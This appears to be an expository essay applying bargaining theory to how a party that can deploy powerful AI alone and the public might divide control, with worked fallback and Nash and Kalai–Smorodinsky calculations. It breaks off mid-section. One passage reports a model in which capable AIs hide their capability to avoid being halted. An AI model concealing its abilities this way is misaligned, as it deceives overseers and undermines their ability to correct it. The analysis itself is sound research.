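# Bargaining with a party that can deploy powerful AI alone: fallback payoffs, threats and impatience

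## The bargain over whom a powerful AI serves

Bargaining theory, a branch of game theory, studies how parties who could gain from an agreement divide the gain. AI researchers have applied it to how several parties with different values might share control of one powerful AI system. One party may be able to deploy the system without the others, and that ability affects the terms it can ask for.

Here, "the developer" means the party that can deploy a powerful AI alone, whether it is a company or a state, and "the public" means everyone else with a stake in the AI. Treating the public as one bargaining party keeps the arithmetic manageable, although real publics are divided. The developer deploys alone when it uses the AI for its own ends without an agreement. How much can it expect to get from an agreement, given that it could deploy alone?

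### Two nations and one machine

*Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (2026) argues that the larger a group of people is, the fewer preferences all its members share, until practically none remain. Discussions of AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems act on the goals people want them to have, often refer to "human values" as if all humans held the same ones, which the paper disputes. If the paper is right, people have to negotiate over whose values an AI will act on.

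In *Servant of Many Masters*, Critch and Russell (2017) describe two nations, allies or adversaries, that must decide whether to cooperate in deploying a very powerful and autonomous AI. The nations could own one system jointly. But if they cannot agree on the system's policy, each may prefer to build its own, and the two may race to develop ever more powerful military AI. Critch and Russell think everyone loses in such a race, because each nation has less time to make its system safe.

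*Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* (Critch, 2017), an earlier version of the work, argues more bluntly that it is moot to ask whose values a shared system ought to serve unless both parties find sharing attractive. If one side would rather walk away, even from a morally admirable division, the shared system will never exist. Critch adds that difficult or complicated talks themselves make walking away more likely.

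Either nation in this story can build its own AI, whereas in the bargain between a developer and the public, only the developer can go ahead alone, and the public has to live with the result. Bargaining theory still applies. Mohseni (2026), in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry*, lists three requirements: the parties can have different preferences, each can affect the other's payoff, and the division depends on what would happen if they stopped cooperating. The parties don't have to meet or make explicit offers. DiGiovanni, in *A high-level model of AI bargaining*, uses "bargaining" just as broadly, for any attempt to resolve a dispute over resources, from litigation to diplomacy between national AI projects. Mohseni mainly discusses a bargain between humans and AI systems with goals of their own, but where the AI remains a tool, as it does here, the other party is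 whoever controls it.

### What the terms mean when the good is influence

Payoffs in bargaining theory are utilities, numbers that represent how much a party wants each outcome, including outcomes that depend on chance. In *The Bargaining Problem*, Nash (1950) gives the example of a Mr. Smith who will receive either a Buick or a Cadillac, depending on a coin toss. The utility of that prospect is halfway between the utilities of the two cars. Influence over an AI can be measured the same way. If 1 is the utility of an AI that acts wholly on a party's wishes and 0 is the utility of one that acts wholly on the other side's, a payoff of 0.90 means that the party likes its position exactly as much as a 90% chance of the first and a 10% chance of the second.

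Utility may not be proportional to resources. *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026), from the research organisation Forethought, describes a scenario in which the United States and China have even chances of gaining a lead large enough to take almost everything. (AGI is artificial general intelligence, AI that can do roughly whatever a human mind can.) The winner would control 10,000 units of resources and the loser 1. If each country cares about the order of magnitude of what it controls, this gamble is worth only as much to it as 100 units for certain, while an even split would give it 5,000. The gain from agreeing comes entirely from removing the risk, since the gamble yields slightly more than the split on average, at 5,000.5 units each.

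Each policy the AI could follow gives the developer one payoff and the public another, and the set of possible agreements consists of all such pairs. Critch also includes lotteries, in which the AI draws a random number once, at the start, to decide which policy it will follow permanently. Lotteries let the parties divide influence as finely as they like, even if each policy is all-or-nothing. An agreement is efficient, or Pareto-optimal, when no other possible agreement would make one party better off without making the other worse off.

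Critch and Russell prove that a policy is efficient exactly when it maximizes some weighted sum of the two parties' expected utilities. The parties can therefore be described as bargaining over the weights, but a party's weight is not its share of the payoff. Suppose that whatever one party gains, the other loses. A weight of 0.51 on the developer's utility then makes the AI serve the developer alone, and at equal weights every division scores the same. A payoff of 0.90 for the developer therefore does not imply a weight of 0.90 in the AI's objective.

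The fallback, or disagreement point, is the pair of payoffs the two sides get if they never agree. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) notes that the designer of a system for several parties must specify a fallback for each but usually leaves it implicit. The fallback is easy to confuse with the status quo. Mohseni distinguishes them by noting that bargaining guarantees a party only its fallback, which a stronger party may be able to push below what the weaker one had before the two met. The public could understand and accept a deal and still end up worse off than before the AI existed.

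Nash's 1950 model assumes that neither party can affect the other's well-being without the other's consent, which Nash called the simpler case. A developer that deploys a powerful AI alone can do this, so the model does not cover it. The fallback payoffs then depend on what the parties choose to do without a deal. Nash analyzed this situation three years later in the variable-threat game, in which each side first commits to an action it will take if talks fail.

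The surplus is the value an agreement creates beyond the sum of the two fallback payoffs. Adding payoffs together requires transferable utility, the assumption that value can pass between the parties one for one. Money often comes close enough, at least over a modest range of sums, but influence over an AI may not. In Critch and Russell's example of two people dividing a cake, half the cake is worth 20 to either of them and the whole cake 30. If one person takes everything instead of half, the loser gives up 20 and the winner gains only 10. If influence is like that cake, a compromise is better for both parties than a lottery between the extremes, and the total available depends on how they divide it. Transferable utility describes a less favourable case, in which the parties can do no better than a lottery between the developer's favourite policy and the public's. This simplification makes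 the effect of the fallback easy to see.

### The running example

Let control over the AI be worth 1 in total. If the developer deploys alone, it gets 0.90, the public gets 0.02, and the remaining 0.08 is lost. The loss could come from resistance, duplicated work, or the absence of help that the public would have given under a deal. The numbers are illustrative, and nobody has measured them.

A fallback of 0.90 represents a developer in a commanding position, and a technical lead might not be enough to secure it. According to *Corporations Constituting Intelligence*, an essay in the *California Law Review Online*, Anthropic's constitution for its AI model Claude instructs Claude to refuse to help concentrate power illegitimately, even if Anthropic asks. A developer whose own AI would refuse such a request has a worse fallback than its technology suggests.

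With 0.90 and 0.02 as the fallbacks, the surplus is 1 − 0.92 = 0.08. This is already enough for a first result. Write x for the developer's payoff under an agreement. If the agreement is efficient, the public gets 1 − x. The developer accepts only if x is at least 0.90. The public accepts only if 1 − x is at least 0.02, which means that x is at most 0.98. Hence

0.90 ≤ x ≤ 0.98.

These bounds on the developer's share of the total hold under any rule for dividing the gains, as long as both parties accept the outcome and nothing is wasted. The Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky solutions, the two rules that matter most later on, each pick a point inside the range. More generally, if the fallbacks are a for the developer and b for the public, the developer gets between a and 1 − b, and the width of the range is the surplus. The condition that no party ends up below its fallback is called individual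 rationality. Roth (1977) showed in *Individual Rationality and Nash's Solution to the Bargaining Problem* that this condition can replace efficiency among the assumptions from which Nash derived his solution.

Political scientists find a similar range in the study of war. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon (1995) considered two states, A and B, that can fight over an issue worth 1. State A wins with probability p, and fighting costs A and B c_A and c_B respectively. Both states then prefer to war any settlement that gives A between p − c_A and p + c_B. The width of this range equals the combined cost of the war. In the running example, the range runs from 0.90 to 0.98, so the combined cost of failing to agree is 0.08.

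The range is much wider in Fearon's example, in which two people can either agree on how to split $100 or pay $20 each to fight for all of it at even odds. Fighting is worth $30 to each of them, so both prefer any split that gives each more than $30, which leaves $40 open to negotiation. The developer and the public have only 0.08 to negotiate over because deploying alone wastes so little. Even if the public had no fallback, the developer's fallback of 0.90 would limit the range to between 0.90 and 1.

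Fearon's result depends on three assumptions, and so does its application to AI. The first is that the parties roughly agree on what would happen without a deal. If both people in the $100 example are sure they would win, each values fighting at $80 and no split can satisfy both. Likewise, a public that put its fallback at 0.12 would reject every offer that a developer with a fallback of 0.90 could accept. Fearon also assumes that neither side enjoys risk for its own sake, and that the parties can divide the issue finely enough to reach a split within the bargaining range.

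Fearon doubts that indivisibility often causes wars, since states can pay each other, link one issue to another, or draw lots. He notes that Mafia families have apparently used lotteries to allocate construction contracts without fighting over them. But before the Franco-Prussian War, probably nobody considered having the rival candidates for the Spanish throne take turns. Critch's lotteries solve the indivisibility problem for an AI in theory, but a government or an electorate might not let a random draw decide whom such a powerful technology obeys.

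The exact bounds also depend on transferable utility. If the AI could follow compromise policies that both sides preferred to a lottery, the developer could get somewhat more than 0.98 while the public still got its 0.02, or the public could get more than 0.10 while the developer still got its 0.90.

### Share of the total and share of the surplus

The developer's payoff can be measured as its share of the total, x, or as its share of the surplus, s, which is the fraction of the 0.08 that it captures on top of its fallback of 0.90. The two are related by x = 0.90 + 0.08s.

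| Developer's share of the surplus | Developer's share of the total | Public's share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| 25% | 0.92 | 0.08 |
| 50% | 0.94 | 0.06 |
| 75% | 0.96 | 0.04 |
| 100% | 0.98 | 0.02 |

In the running example, an equal division of the surplus leaves the developer with 94% of the total, because its fallback is already 0.90. The same deal can seem biased when described by the developer's share and balanced when described as an equal split of the gains. If each side had a fallback of 0.40 and the surplus were 0.20, the same rule would give each side 0.50. In the running example, the developer would reject an equal division of the total, because 0.50 is less than its fallback.

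Nalebuff (2023), in *Split the Pie*, argues that negotiators should equally split the surplus, the extra amount their agreement creates, whereas most people try to divide the total. In one example, two investors, Anju and Bharat, can earn $50 and $400 separately or $750 together, so the surplus is $300. Since neither can create it without the other, Nalebuff gives each half, which leaves Anju with $200 and Bharat with $550. Most people instead propose the same rate of return for both. That seems neutral, but it gives Anju $150 and Bharat $600, so Bharat gets two thirds of the surplus.

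The same mistake would leave the public with little more than its fallback. Dividing the total in proportion to the fallbacks, 0.90 to 0.02, gives the developer about 0.978 and nearly 98% of the surplus, even though it sounds even-handed. Nalebuff also claims that both sides always have equal power in a negotiation, however unequal their size. This is at least arguable as a claim about the surplus. But an equal split of the surplus would still leave the developer ahead in the total by the full difference between the fallbacks.

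Either side can gain at most 0.08 from hard bargaining. That would increase the developer's payoff by less than a tenth over what it can get anyway, but would increase the public's payoff fivefold, from 0.02 to 0.10.

### The order of the calculation

Working out the developer's payoff takes five steps, and the later ones can change the inputs to the earlier ones.

1. Estimate the fallbacks, meaning what each side would get if the developer deployed alone. These set the bounds on the developer's share of the total.
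2. Choose a division rule and apply it to find the developer's share of the surplus. Add that part of the surplus to its fallback to get its share of the total.
3. Look for threats. If either side can commit in advance to a different action in case the talks fail, the fallbacks from the first step may be wrong, and one also has to decide which threats should count.
4. Bring in timing: what each side receives while the talks drag on, how fast delay eats into the value of a deal for each of them, and whether either can leave for good.
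5. Add the race. A rival who might deploy first changes both what the developer can expect from going alone and what it loses by waiting, so one has to run the earlier steps again with new numbers.

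## Estimating what each side gets if talks fail

The fallback payoffs used so far, 0.90 for the developer and 0.02 for the public, are assumptions. In a real case, an analyst would have to estimate them. Overestimating the developer's fallback by 0.05 would mean underestimating the most the public can get by the same amount. Nobody can observe the fallbacks before the talks fail, so it makes sense to estimate each one from parts that are easier to judge.

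### A contest with a winner

The quickest method is to treat a breakdown in talks as a war, as Fearon's model does. Goldstein's *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* calculates each side's payoff from only two numbers, one side's chance of winning and the fraction of the resources that fighting destroys. The winner takes what is left. A side with a 50% chance of winning a war that destroys 20% of the resources can expect 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.40 of the original resources. If its chance of winning were 30%, its opponent could expect 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56.

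The running example fits this method if the developer wins with probability 0.978 and the conflict destroys 8% of the total. The developer then expects 0.978 × 0.92, or about 0.90, and the public expects 0.022 × 0.92, or about 0.02. But a developer that deploys alone may never fight anyone. It may do without the public's help and pay some fines, while the public loses jobs and influence. A single figure for destruction combines these effects, although a policy could change one without changing the others.

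### The parts of each fallback

Mohseni's model treats them separately. Because the AI remains a tool here, the developer who controls it takes the AI's place in every formula. This substitution assumes the AI is perfectly aligned with whoever controls it, so it only partly holds for a model that might refuse some of its developer's orders.

The two sides divide one unit of resources, and four numbers describe their positions:

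- Independence, θ, is the fraction of its full output that the developer's AI can produce without the public. At θ = 0 it depends on the public completely, and at θ = 1 it doesn't need the public at all.
- The developer's cost of conflict, γ, is the output the developer loses because the public fights back. It is a fraction of what the developer would produce with all the resources and the public's full cooperation.
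- The public's cost of conflict, δ, is the fraction of its payoff before the AI existed that the public loses if the talks fail.
- Bargaining power, p, runs from 0 to 1 and covers the developer's other advantages, such as patience, speed and the ability to commit itself. It affects how the parties divide the gains but changes neither fallback.

The public can therefore withhold 1 − θ and inflict γ. *The Digital Gorilla* (2026) lists pressures on companies that one can sort this way. Consumer choice, strikes and government procurement belong under 1 − θ because they work by withholding something, while litigation, taxation and antitrust enforcement belong under γ. Entering a strike under both headings counts the same loss twice.

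The public's loss δ doesn't require violence either, because a developer that can outbid everyone else for land, energy and materials reduces what the public keeps.

Let κ be the AI's capability, meaning its output per unit of resources, and let b be the public's payoff before the AI existed. The fallbacks are

developer: κ(θ − γ)

public: (1 − δ)b.

With κ = 1, the developer's fallback is a share of the total. The running example's fallback of 0.90 could mean that the developer needs some help but fears no retaliation (θ = 0.90, γ = 0), or that it needs no help but would suffer from fines or sabotage (θ = 1, γ = 0.10). The bargain is the same in both cases today, but automation would weaken the public's position in the first case, while better defences against retaliation would weaken it in the second.

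The public's 0.02 is a share of resources, but Mohseni measures the human payoff by how well off people are, so the fallback payoff has to be converted into a share. A share y of the resources gives people a payoff of 1 − e^(−sy), where s is the productivity of resources in human hands. Before the AI, people had everything at s = 1, so b = 1 − e^(−1), or about 0.63. Suppose, for illustration, that the AI raises s to 5 and that the public loses 85% of its earlier payoff in a breakdown (δ = 0.85). Its fallback payoff is then 0.15 × 0.63, or about 0.095. A 2% share of the resources under an agreement would leave it equally well off, since 1 − e^(−0.1) is also about 0.095, which matches the 0.02 in the running example.

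Estimating θ from outside may be the hardest part. Goldstein notes that no one knows how to convert an AI's test score into its chance of winning a conflict, and that both sides have reasons to bluff. Mohseni considers a case where humans would halt any AI they knew to be highly capable, and such AIs are not too common. Every highly capable AI, even a well-aligned one, then hides its capability if it loses less by hiding than the value of continuing multiplied by the chance of escaping detection. If the detection rate is 30%, for example, an AI hides when doing so loses it less than 70% of the value of continuing.

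A developer that expected regulators to stop it would have the same incentive to look weak. But a developer that is bargaining wants to look independent, because a higher θ means a better fallback. The public therefore can't correct for bias in the developer's statements by always adjusting them in the same direction.

### The most an indifferent developer will leave

Suppose the developer puts no weight on the public's welfare. It gives up resources only to secure cooperation or avoid retaliation. If it leaves the public a share y and the public cooperates, it produces κ(1 − y). If the talks fail, it gets κ(θ − γ). It prefers the agreement when

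κ(1 − y) > κ(θ − γ).

Dividing by κ and rearranging gives

y < 1 − θ + γ.

The public can't get more than this share of the total from an indifferent developer, whatever rule the parties use to divide the gains. This is the same limit found earlier from the developer's fallback.

| Independence θ | Developer's cost of conflict γ | Developer's fallback, share of the total | Ceiling on the public's share of the total |
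|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0 | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| 0.90 | 0.15 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The ability to impose a loss of 0.15 on the developer thus raises the public's ceiling from 0.10 to 0.25, but the public's actual gain depends on how the surplus is divided. If the public's own fallback stays at 0.02, the surplus grows from 0.08 to 0.23. With an equal division, the developer gets 0.75 + 0.115 = 0.865 of the total, down from 0.94. The public gets 0.135 instead of 0.06, a gain of half the loss it could impose. This calculation assumes that the public would carry out the retaliation, which may hurt the public as well. Threats chosen for their effect on the bargain need a separate analysis.

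### Why capability cancels, and when it comes back

κ drops out because it multiplies what the developer produces alone and what it produces with the public's help by the same factor. Suppose θ = 0.90 and γ = 0. At κ = 1, the developer produces 0.9 alone and 1 with help. At κ = 1,000, it produces 900 alone and 1,000 with help. In both cases, the developer will give up at most a tenth of the resources for that help. More capability hurts the public in this model only if something else changes with it, such as the developer's independence.

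Retaliation works differently, because γ is a fraction of what the AI can produce. If the public can destroy at most 0.15 units of output, however capable the AI becomes, then at κ = 1, γ is 0.15 and the ceiling is 0.25. At κ = 10, γ is 0.015 and the ceiling is 0.115. At κ = 100, the ceiling is 0.1015, which is almost the same as what the public could get by withholding its help. Goldstein similarly assumes that conflict harms the stronger side less as the gap in power widens, and therefore limits the analysis to AI with roughly human-level power.

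A fine with a fixed maximum deters less as the AI becomes more valuable, but a penalty that takes away the use of the AI could grow with that value. The US government restricted use in this way in June 2026, when the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to deny all foreign nationals access to its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. To comply, Anthropic disabled both models for every customer but kept its other models available, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The government lifted the controls on June 30. The letter lifting them also confined Mythos 5 to approved US organisations, according to the Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets*. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic promised officials early access to future models, and computing power for government tests, partly continuing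 earlier cooperation.

The more valuable a model is, the more its developer loses from such an order. But an estimate of γ also has to account for how long the order lasts and whether it survives in court. This order kept the models offline for less than three weeks, and Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* describes its legal backing as novel and uncertain. A government that can issue such orders also won't necessarily use them on behalf of everyone else.

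### Better than no deal, worse than before

Mohseni compares each party's fallback with a no-interaction baseline, which is what that party would have if the other were absent. The public's baseline is b, its payoff before the AI. The developer's baseline is κθ, what its AI could produce if it had all the resources and the public neither helped nor resisted.

With resources five times as productive, the public needs one fifth of them to be as well off as before, because 1 − e^(−5 × 0.20) equals b. In the running example, however, every acceptable agreement gives the public between 0.02 and 0.10 of the total. An equal division of the surplus gives it 0.06, which is worth about 0.26 to it. A rational public accepts this because it would get only 0.095 without a deal, even though it had 0.63 before anyone built the AI. Both sides prefer the agreement to no deal, and no resources are wasted,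 but the public is still worse off than before because the AI's arrival reduced what the public would get without a deal.

With γ = 0.15, the public could in principle recover its old position, since the ceiling of 0.25 exceeds the 0.20 it needs. But an equal division of the surplus would give it only 0.135. And if the public did get 0.20 or more, the developer would keep at most 0.80, less than the 0.90 it could have had with no public to resist it. Mohseni therefore doesn't count this as mutually beneficial. Both parties can exceed their baselines only if the developer depends on the public enough, which in this example means a θ below 0.80. Mohseni uses the baseline to test the hope that people will be better off because of AI, and leaves open whether it is the right standard of fairness.

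The AI's dependence on people makes such an agreement possible, but whether the public gets it depends on bargaining power. The AI reaches full productivity only if the public receives enough to keep its workers, institutions and infrastructure going. Suppose this takes 5% of the resources. As p approaches 1, an indifferent developer leaves the public exactly 5%, or just enough to match its fallback if that is worth more. In the running example, the public would get 0.05 instead of 0.02, because the developer would lose the help it wants if it paid less. The developer would get 0.95 of the total, about 63% of the surplus. This can happen even when the AI depends on people completely, since a worker the developer can't do without may still earn only enough to keep working.

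To illustrate the decline, Mohseni follows a hypothetical path along which capability, independence, the human cost of conflict and the AI's bargaining power all rise together. People need a third of the resources to stay as well off as before, and the ceiling allows them that much until θ reaches about 0.67. But they become worse off than before at a θ of about 0.34, because the AI's bargaining power has also grown. A wider search over 16,384 combinations of parameters shows the same gap. With an AI that doesn't care about humans, a mutually beneficial agreement was possible in 62.3% of the combinations, but the weighted Nash solution that Mohseni uses produced one in 36.8%. These percentages depend on the parameter ranges Mohseni chose and are not probabilities.

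### When the public can be undercut

This analysis treats the public as one party that can withhold its help as a block. If the developer can get the same help from any of several identical groups, each group gets only its fallback payoff, however badly the developer needs the help.

The argument is that the groups would undercut one another. Each group names the payoff it requires, and the developer picks the group that asks for least. If that group is getting more than its fallback, another can ask for slightly less, take its place and still get more than its own fallback. The undercutting stops only when the lowest demand has fallen to the fallback. With identical groups that together have the public's fallback of 0.02, the developer in the running example would take the whole surplus and get 0.98 of the total, so the 0.10 ceiling would still be correct but of no use to anyone.

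A coalition can prevent this if it controls the supply jointly. *Collective Bargaining in the Information Economy Can Address AI-Driven Power Concentration* (2025) argues that organisations representing large pools of data have bargaining power that individuals lack. Competition among AIs also helps. If several AIs compete to work with the same people, they bid the human share up to 1 − θ, but no higher, because at that point the winner does no better than it would alone. Mohseni warns that copies of one model, or models from one company, may bargain as a single party.

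Control over something scarce, such as chips, gives leverage only to whoever holds it. In one of Mohseni's computed examples, 5% of the population controls what the AI depends on. This group stays above its old position until θ reaches 0.92, even if the AI gives its welfare no weight. When θ is 0.5, the other 95% need the AI to give their welfare a weight of 0.81 to avoid ending up worse off than before. Most of that difference comes from the assumption that they also have less bargaining power and more to lose. That assumption is still worth stating in any real estimate, because an average for "the public" can look good while most people in it are losing.

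### What the model assumes, and the objections to it

Mohseni assumes, but does not prove, that as AI becomes more capable, its independence and bargaining power grow, humans lose more in a conflict, and the losses they can impose shrink relative to the AI's output. New tasks for people might keep appearing, in which case θ need not approach 1. But *Position* (2026), which argues for taxing AI use, compares a government that taxes AI instead of workers with states that live on oil revenue. A government that no longer needs its citizens' labour has less reason to serve them. This is relevant because the developer may be a state.

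The ceiling also assumes indifference. A developer that cares about the public gives up resources voluntarily, and once θ = 1 and γ = 0 the public has nothing else to rely on. Let α be the weight the developer puts on the public's payoff, with 1 − α on its own output. For the public to regain its old position by this route, α must be at least

κy_h / (κy_h + b),

where y_h is the share the public needs. With y_h = 0.20, this is 0.76 at κ = 10 and 0.97 at κ = 100. The exact values depend on the units of the two payoffs. The climb towards 1 depends on a further premise, that the stronger side's goals are insatiable, so that extra resources keep gaining value for it relative to their value for the public. A developer that eventually has enough would need to care much less.

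A richer economy could support people on a small fraction of its resources, and Mohseni agrees that growth can reduce how much the other side must care about people to provide for them. But an indifferent party with nothing to gain or fear from people still loses by leaving them anything, even if they need very little. People also need some land, food and energy, and technology can reduce those needs only so far.

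The economist Noah Smith argues that people could keep well-paid jobs even if AI were better at everything, because the amount of AI is limited. Mohseni replies that this shows only that people add something, which means θ is below 1. They must add more than they need to receive. In the running example, the public needs 0.20 but adds only 0.10 when θ = 0.90.

Mohseni argues that some very unequal partnerships in biology, which seem to offer a more hopeful precedent, have lasted because the stronger partner needs the weaker one or controls its reproduction. Mitochondria have lived inside their hosts' cells for a very long time, and people have kept domesticated animals for millennia. But the microbe *Monocercomonoides* lost its mitochondrion after acquiring another way to do the same job, and the number of horses and mules in the United States collapsed once tractors and motor vehicles replaced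 them.

Mohseni concedes more to the objection that a party with no need for people could leave them alone. If that party can get everything it wants without affecting what people have, then δ = 0 and their fallback is as good as their old position. The claim that people end up worse off therefore requires a positive δ, which means the stronger party must want the same resources they do.

Law might still protect the weaker side. *AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) proposes giving AI systems legal rights, including rights to make contracts and own property, so that trade with humans becomes more attractive than conflict. Mohseni points out that this works only while continued trade is worth more to the AI than breaking the rules, and the gains from trade disappear as θ approaches 1. Courts and regulators can also keep γ high, but only if penalties stay large relative to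 what the AI can produce. If a law still bound the stronger party after people had lost all other leverage, it would protect them, but they would depend on whoever enforced it, which might be another AI.

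## Dividing the gains by the Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky rules

The fallbacks put the developer's share of the total between 0.90 and 0.98. Choosing a single number in that range requires a rule for dividing the gains. The Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky rules were published 25 years apart and share most of their assumptions.

In the survey *Cooperative Game Theoretical Approaches to Negotiation and Group Decision*, Kıbrıs (2008) points out that such a rule can be used either to predict what rational bargainers will agree on, as Nash intended, or to advise an arbitrator on what to recommend. A prediction that the developer will get 94% of the total doesn't imply that it deserves that share.

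### Nash's assumptions and formula

Nash imagined two highly rational people, equally skilled at bargaining, who know each other's preferences. Instead of modelling their offers, he listed conditions that a reasonable outcome should meet:

- **Efficiency.** No other possible agreement is better for both parties.
- **Symmetry.** If the situation looks the same from both sides, both parties gain the same amount.
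- **Scale invariance.** Measuring a party's utility in different units, or from a different zero, doesn't change which agreement the parties reach.
- **Independence of irrelevant alternatives.** If the parties would choose some agreement from a large set, they also choose it from any smaller set that still contains it.

Only one rule meets all four conditions. Let u₁ and u₂ be the payoffs of the developer and the public, and d₁ and d₂ their fallbacks. The Nash solution is the agreement that maximizes the product of the gains,

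(u₁ − d₁)(u₂ − d₂),

among agreements that leave neither party below its fallback.

The proof starts with the agreement that has the largest product of gains, with utilities rescaled so that each party gains 1 from it. The two gains from any other agreement then add up to at most 2, because otherwise a lottery between that agreement and the first would have a larger product. The set of all pairs of gains that add up to at most 2 is therefore a symmetric set that contains the original one. Efficiency and symmetry require the parties to choose gains of 1 and 1 from this larger set. By independence, they must choose the same agreement from the original set.

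The calculation has three steps:

1. Write the public's payoff as a function of the developer's, using only efficient agreements.
2. Subtract each party's fallback from its payoff.
3. Multiply the two gains and find the agreement at which the product is largest.

With transferable utility, the product in the running example is (x − 0.90)(0.98 − x), where x is the developer's share of the total. The two factors add up to 0.08, and the product of two numbers with a fixed sum is largest when they are equal. Each side therefore gains 0.04, half of the surplus, so the developer gets 0.94 of the total and the public gets 0.06.

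Rasmusen (2020) notes in *Back to Bargaining Basics* that this case needs only efficiency and symmetry. The other two conditions matter when utility isn't transferable. In an example of Nash's, Bill and Jack barter a pen, a bat and other small goods without money, and under his solution Bill gains 12 and Jack gains 5. These gains can't be compared, because each person's utility has its own arbitrary units. If Bill and Jack could also pay each other in money, and each valued money in proportion to the amount, their profits, measured in money, would be equal.

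The result depends heavily on the symmetry condition, which applies only to the gains, so one side's fallback of 0.90 does not rule it out. Rasmusen's model gives a strategic reason to expect equal gains. Each party chooses how tough to be, and being tougher wins it a bigger share of the gains but makes the talks more likely to collapse. The party with the bigger share has more to lose from a collapse and so less reason to be tough, which brings the shares back to half each. This applies even to a developer that would keep 0.90 anyway, because, like the public, it stands to lose only its gain.

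An efficient outcome is less certain in that model because the talks can collapse. In one version they collapse half the time, which would reduce the expected payoffs in the running example to 0.92 for the developer and 0.04 for the public. Rasmusen can make collapse arbitrarily rare by choosing a different formula for the risk, and the parties still split the gains evenly.

### The Kalai–Smorodinsky rule

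Kalai and Smorodinsky (1975), in *Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem*, kept Nash's other conditions but replaced independence with individual monotonicity. Under this condition, a party must not end up worse off when new agreements become possible and the most the other party could get stays the same.

The Nash solution violates this condition. Suppose an AI can follow the developer's favourite policy, which gives the developer 100% of its maximum possible gain and the public 0%, the public's favourite, which does the reverse, or a compromise that gives each side 75% of its maximum. Lotteries between these policies are also possible. The Nash solution is the compromise. Engineers then find a policy that gives the developer 100% and the public 70%. The old agreements are all still available and neither side's maximum has changed, but the Nash solution moves to the new policy and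 the public falls from 75% to 70%. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution is instead a lottery between the new policy and the public's favourite that gives each side about 77% on average.

The steps are:

1. Find the most each party could get from an agreement that leaves the other at least its fallback.
2. Subtract the party's own fallback, which gives its largest possible gain.
3. Find the efficient agreement that gives both parties the same fraction of their largest possible gains.

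In the running example, the maximum payoffs are 0.98 and 0.10, so each side could gain at most 0.08, and the condition is

(x − 0.90)/0.08 = (0.98 − x)/0.08.

This again gives x = 0.94, so the developer gets 94% of the total and half of the surplus. The two rules give the same split because transferable utility makes the bargain symmetric once the fallbacks are subtracted.

The two rules would give different results if the developer's share were capped. Suppose a law forbids any agreement that gives the developer more than 0.95 of the total. The Nash solution remains 0.94, because the law rules out only agreements the parties wouldn't have chosen. Under the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule, the developer's largest possible gain falls to 0.05 while the public's stays at 0.08, so the developer gets about 0.931 of the total and 38% of the surplus. A regulator who believes in the Nash rule would therefore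 expect a cap to do nothing unless it is below 0.94, while one who believes in the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule would expect even a loose cap to help the public.

It isn't obvious which is right. Independence seems sensible if the parties compare only agreements they might sign, but people often argue from what they could have hoped for. Kıbrıs thinks different negotiations may call for different conditions.

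### When the public's returns diminish

The two rules can also differ without a cap if one side values its first bit of influence much more than later bits. Suppose x is still both the developer's share of control and its utility, but the public's utility is √(1 − x). The first 0.01 of control is then worth 0.10 to the public, and the next 0.01 only about 0.04. To keep the algebra simple, suppose also that the public gets nothing if the talks fail, so the fallbacks are 0.90 and 0. The two sides are now negotiating over 0.10 of control.

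The Nash solution maximizes (x − 0.90)√(1 − x). Setting the derivative to zero gives

2(1 − x) = x − 0.90,

so x is about 0.967. The developer gets 96.7% of the total and two thirds of the 0.10 that was open to negotiation.

For the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, let s be the public's fraction of that 0.10. The developer gets a fraction 1 − s of its largest possible gain, and the public gets √s of its own. The solution makes these fractions equal, so 1 − s = √s and s is about 0.382. The developer gets about 0.962 of the total and 62% of the amount open to negotiation.

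Kıbrıs obtains the same split in an example where the European Union and a candidate country negotiate a tariff between 0 and 1. The candidate prefers a high tariff but has diminishing returns. The Nash rule sets the tariff at 0.33 and the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule sets it at 0.38.

Both rules give the public less than half of what is open to negotiation, but the Nash rule gives it less because it maximizes the product of the two sides' gains, which depends on percentage changes in those gains. At an even split, each side has 0.05 of the 0.10. Moving 0.001 of control from the public to the developer raises the developer's gain by 2%. The public loses 2% of its control but only about 1% of its utility, because its utility grows with the square root of its control. The product therefore rises, and further transfers keep raising it until the public has 0.033, where another transfer would lower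 the public's utility by the same percentage that it raises the developer's gain.

One way to explain this is through risk. A party with diminishing returns prefers a modest share for certain to a gamble on a larger one, so it is less willing to risk a breakdown for a little more. Kıbrıs reports a general result from 1981 that, under either rule, a party does better when its opponent becomes more risk-averse.

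An arbitrator might think it fairer to give the public more, because the public in this example cares intensely about having some influence. The Nash rule can't account for this, because scale invariance rules out comparing how much the two sides care.

Dropping scale invariance doesn't automatically help the public, though. The egalitarian rule, which gives both sides equal gains in raw utility, would give the developer about 0.992 of the total here, because in these units even a small share of control is worth a lot to the public. If the public's utility were measured in units about three times as large, its greatest possible gain would be 0.10, the same as the developer's, and the egalitarian rule would give the developer 0.962, as Kalai–Smorodinsky does. Anyone who uses the egalitarian rule therefore has to defend a choice of units first.

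The public also has a reason to hide its preferences. If it could convince the developer that its utility was proportional to control, the Nash rule would give it 0.05 instead of 0.033. Kıbrıs works through a version of the tariff example in which each side declares its utility function, and each does best by acting as if it were indifferent to risk. If both do this, they split what is open to negotiation equally. The Nash rule's penalty for diminishing returns therefore applies mainly to a party whose preferences the other side can observe, and a public that debates its fears openly may find them hard to conceal.

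### Better fallbacks and smaller surpluses

With transferable utility, the developer gets its fallback plus half the surplus under both rules, which simplifies to

x = (1 + d₁ − d₂)/2.

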